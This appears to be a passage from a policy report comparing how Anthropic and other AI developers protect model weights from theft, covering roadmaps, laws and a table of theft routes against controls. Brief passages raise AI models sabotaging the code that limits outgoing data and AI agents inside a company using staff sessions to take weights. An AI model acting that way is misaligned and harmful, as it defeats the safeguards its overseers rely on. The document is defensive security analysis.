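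Anthropic explains the split as a collective action problem, arguing that if one careful developer paused to improve its defences while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. This argument is stronger for pauses than for security. A developer has reason to protect its own weights even if competitors' defences are weak, because the weights still have commercial value. Anthropic does promise to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

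Anthropic now has a public roadmap of dated security goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as firm commitments. The main goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. But Anthropic also thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates are right, a model that needs SL4 security could arrive several months before Anthropic meets that goal, and Anthropic has not said that meeting it would amount to SL4.

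Anthropic's roadmap also lists, under *Previous goals*, its candidate projects from February. They included a study of confidential computing for all model development, a trial of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk roles, and a trial in which even its own researchers could use models only through an interface that gave no access to the raw weights. All three would help protect against trusted insiders. By April it had chosen two other projects: a small research environment under extreme security, and a way to verify that an answer came from a particular set of weights. The verification project protects against someone secretly altering or swapping a model, but it would not stop a thief from copying the weights. The rejected candidates may have continued elsewhere in the company.

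In May, Anthropic postponed the research environment to concentrate on its general improvements, and doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By October it was more optimistic. It had built prototypes and begun introducing some of the necessary controls, and it planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It had put less effort into the corresponding physical security. It added separate goals for data-centre and platform security as it built more of its own data centres. Owning the buildings reduces Anthropic's dependence on cloud hosts, but makes it responsible for the guards, maintenance contractors and hardware deliveries that those hosts used to manage.

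Another goal, due by 1 January 2027, is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI agents. Google had the evidence against Ding in its logs for more than a year without noticing it, so having AI read all the logs could help a lot. But this only detects theft, and a thief with a fast link could finish copying a model before anyone reacts.

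### The share-offering prospectus

A company that sells shares to the American public has to tell investors what could go wrong. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page October filing. The length is poor evidence of danger, because lawyers list every risk they can think of to protect the company from lawsuits.

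Anthropic warned that its models could develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It also described the possible loss of key staff as a business risk, but each departure of someone with high-level access is also an opportunity to steal model weights.

Anthropic's most relevant warning to investors is about its own models. It said that they write a large and growing share of its code, and that misbehaviour in internal use could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). In 2025 Anthropic was already using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. If models both write and review the code that limits outgoing data, a model's mistake or deliberate sabotage could weaken that limit without any employee intending it.

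### The other four developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a framework for managing severe risks. Their security sections are shorter than Anthropic's and describe their targets in different ways.

| Company and document | Security target | What it leaves out or open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | A "High" standard made up of types of control | Which tier of attacker the controls should stop, and the standard for the most dangerous models |
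| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, September 2025 | SL2 for most dangerous abilities, SL3 or SL4 for models that speed up or automate AI research | At SL2, insiders, criminal syndicates and states |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework*, February 2025 | Access for a small team, with protection against hacking and exfiltration | Which tier of attacker the protection should stop |
| xAI, *Risk Management Framework*, August 2025 | Preventing theft by a motivated non-state actor | States |

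Google DeepMind's target is the easiest to compare because it uses RAND's levels. The target, SL2, is surprisingly low for models that could help with biological weapons, since that level is not meant to stop even a determined criminal gang. Google's actual defences are probably much better, because the company has spent more than fifteen years rebuilding its security since Aurora and the framework recommends only a minimum. But outsiders can hold the company only to what it has published.

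Elsewhere, OpenAI said in 2024 that access to stored weights of unreleased models required approval from more than one person, and that its research systems could send data only to approved internet addresses. Restricting the destination does not limit the amount sent, so if an approved address belongs to a storage service, a thief with an account there may be able to send the whole weights file at full speed. The Hugging Face intrusion also showed that a flaw in internal software can provide a way around such restrictions.

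Meta promises to stop developing any model with critical risks and to protect the weights as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition makes it difficult to say what would count as breaking the promise. Theft isn't a concern for models whose weights Meta publishes.

xAI published its claim about non-state actors in the same month that it sued Xuechen Li for allegedly taking confidential files. Li was an employee, and xAI's case does not depend on any state being involved. If the allegations are true and the files were important enough for the framework to cover them, the standard had already failed against one motivated insider.

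### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by people inside or outside the company. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

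The law therefore requires developers to address insiders but sets no minimum level of security. A company can comply even if it says that it does not try to stop state attackers. It may also keep trade secrets and security details out of the published version. It is not entirely clear whether "unreleased" covers a model that the public can use but not download.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer would probably not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had quietly copied a model and used it for research, although that is one of the thefts the public would most want to know about.

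The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Signatories must state which attackers their security should stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. Suggested measures include limits on output rate, confidential computing where feasible, background checks for people who could reach the weights, and independent security reviews. A signatory can substitute other measures that achieve the same goal. It must also report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it.

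OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed its safety and security chapter. Meta declined, but the Act still applies to it. Anthropic's exclusion of insiders who have access to weight-processing systems may conflict with the code, since those insiders are the most able to steal a model. But Anthropic says separate documents cover legal requirements that go beyond its policy, so the exclusion doesn't show that the company is breaking the code.

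American securities rules, which are not specific to AI, also require a listed company to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The theft of a model would almost certainly be material for a company whose main product is that model. The government can delay disclosure for security reasons, as it did for F5, and no disclosure rule helps if the company never notices the theft.

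### Routes set against controls

The next table shows whether each control would obstruct a thief using a given route, assuming the control covers every copy of the weights. The last column rates how well Anthropic's published plans cover the route. These ratings are judgements. The other four companies disclose too little to rate in the same way.

| Route | Limits on outgoing data | Two-person approval | Hardware keys | Confidential computing | Staff vetting | Supplier review | Anthropic's coverage |
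|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders without access to weight systems | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | Well covered |
| Insiders with that access | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Excluded |
| Deception and stolen logins | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Well covered |
| Software flaws | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Partly covered |
| Suppliers | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly covered |
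| AI agents inside the company | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly covered |

Hardware keys get a "partly" for AI agents because an agent can't touch a physical key, but it can use a session an employee has already opened. Staff vetting gets a "partly" for insiders because Ding and Schulte formed their plans after they were hired. Repeated vetting would work better than a single check.

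Anthropic's security priorities match the ranking best for criminals, who are most likely to use deception and stolen logins. Anthropic has several controls against these methods. The match is weaker for rival companies. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers corporate espionage teams but excludes insiders with access to the weights, who would be a rival's most useful recruits. The match is worst for top states, because ASL-3 excludes both these attackers and the insiders they would most like to recruit.

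### Can controls at the weights replace entry defences?

Limits on outgoing data, two-person approval and confidential computing offer at least some protection against every route in the table, while the other controls each leave several routes open. This supports directing additional security spending to controls close to the weights, especially since no one can be confident which route ranks first. If a company misjudges the ranking, a limit on outgoing data still slows every thief, but a new login system could leave the weights exposed if the thief is an employee.

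That advantage depends on the limit staying in place, but someone has to be able to change it because the company needs to move complete models when it opens a data centre or sends a new version to a cloud host. If an administrator lifts the limit for half an hour, a thief could have enough time to copy the whole model over a fast link, even if the theft would have taken six months under the limit.

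RAND's demand for independent layers has the same problem. If each layer has a 10 percent chance of failing, and the failures are independent, two layers fail together 1 percent of the time and four layers 0.01 percent of the time. If there is also a 0.5 percent chance that one administrator switches off every layer, the chance of complete failure is 1.5 percent with two layers and 0.51 percent with four. Adding four more layers would barely reduce the 0.51 percent, while removing the administrator's ability to switch them all off would reduce it to 0.01 percent.

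RAND's two partial remedies at SL4 are limits enforced in hardware, which are harder to change through software, and a compulsory delay before sensitive actions, which gives others time to object. Anthropic follows the same principle by requiring extra reviews for some changes to its security code, but it has not said how many people can lift its limits on outgoing data or whether any of them can do so alone. The number of people who can lift those limits is a better indicator of insider risk than the number who can open the weights.

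The developer's limit does not protect any copy that a cloud host keeps on machines the developer can't monitor. RAND warns more generally that investing heavily against one type of attack does not make up for neglecting another.

Controls at the weights also protect only the weights. Know-how is too scattered to protect this way, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing it up so that few people know all of it. They accept that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas. But the files Ding took and those Li allegedly took were not weights. A company that neglected logins and staff controls to pay for better limits would be exposed to the thefts that have been most common so far. Defences against entry also protect customers' data and make it harder for an attacker to find the administrator who can lift the limit.

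For a company that already has secure logins and patches quickly, the balance still favours protecting the weights. The case for restricting who can change the limits is even stronger, because doing so is cheap and the public plans barely cover it.

### Outside criticism and the limits of published plans

Some critics doubt that Anthropic meets even its own target. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in late 2025 that weights are no safer than the cloud companies that host them. Anthropic's standard promises protection from corporate espionage teams, but those companies also compete in AI, and an executive or senior engineer at one of them might be able to reach the weights whatever Anthropic does. Anthropic requires hosts to have equivalent controls, which helps against one dishonest engineer. But if a host's management wanted the weights, it would be enforcing those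 controls against itself. Confidential computing would be a better defence, and RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the 2026 policy leaves "almost no meaningful commitments" on releasing models, since Anthropic promises a good argument for safety and then judges the argument itself. His criticism also applies to security wherever the policy asks for a strong argument instead of a fixed standard. Anthropic has answered part of it by requiring an outside review of its risk reports when a model can automate AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company and are free to publish disagreements. For less capable models, outside review is mostly optional.

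Anthropic also plans a yearly third-party review of whether it follows its own policy. The review covers procedure, not outcomes, so reviewers could confirm that the company published every report on time without testing whether a thief could take the weights. Common security certificates have a similar weakness: they are useful evidence that an auditor examined how a company manages security, but they don't show that a capable attacker would fail.

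Outsiders can't easily check the roadmap either, because Anthropic redacts it, partly to avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees get the full version. That is sensible for coordination, but a dishonest employee starts with more information about the company's plans than an outside hacker has. Nobody outside knows how much sensitive detail the full version contains. Anthropic also writes that security depends on the weakest link, yet its goal is to complete a strong majority of the improvements on its list. If it finished 45 out of 50, its security would still depend heavily on the other five.

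Published staffing figures are rare. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles, just above the bottom of its own target range of 5 to 10 percent. The figure doesn't separate people who protect weights from those who manage office laptops, and it doesn't cover the security budget. Anthropic also described simulated attacks by outside testers but published no results. RAND's SL4 measures include repeatedly trying to steal one's own weights. A company could publish how many such attempts it made, how many succeeded and how long it took to notice them, without explaining how any of them worked.
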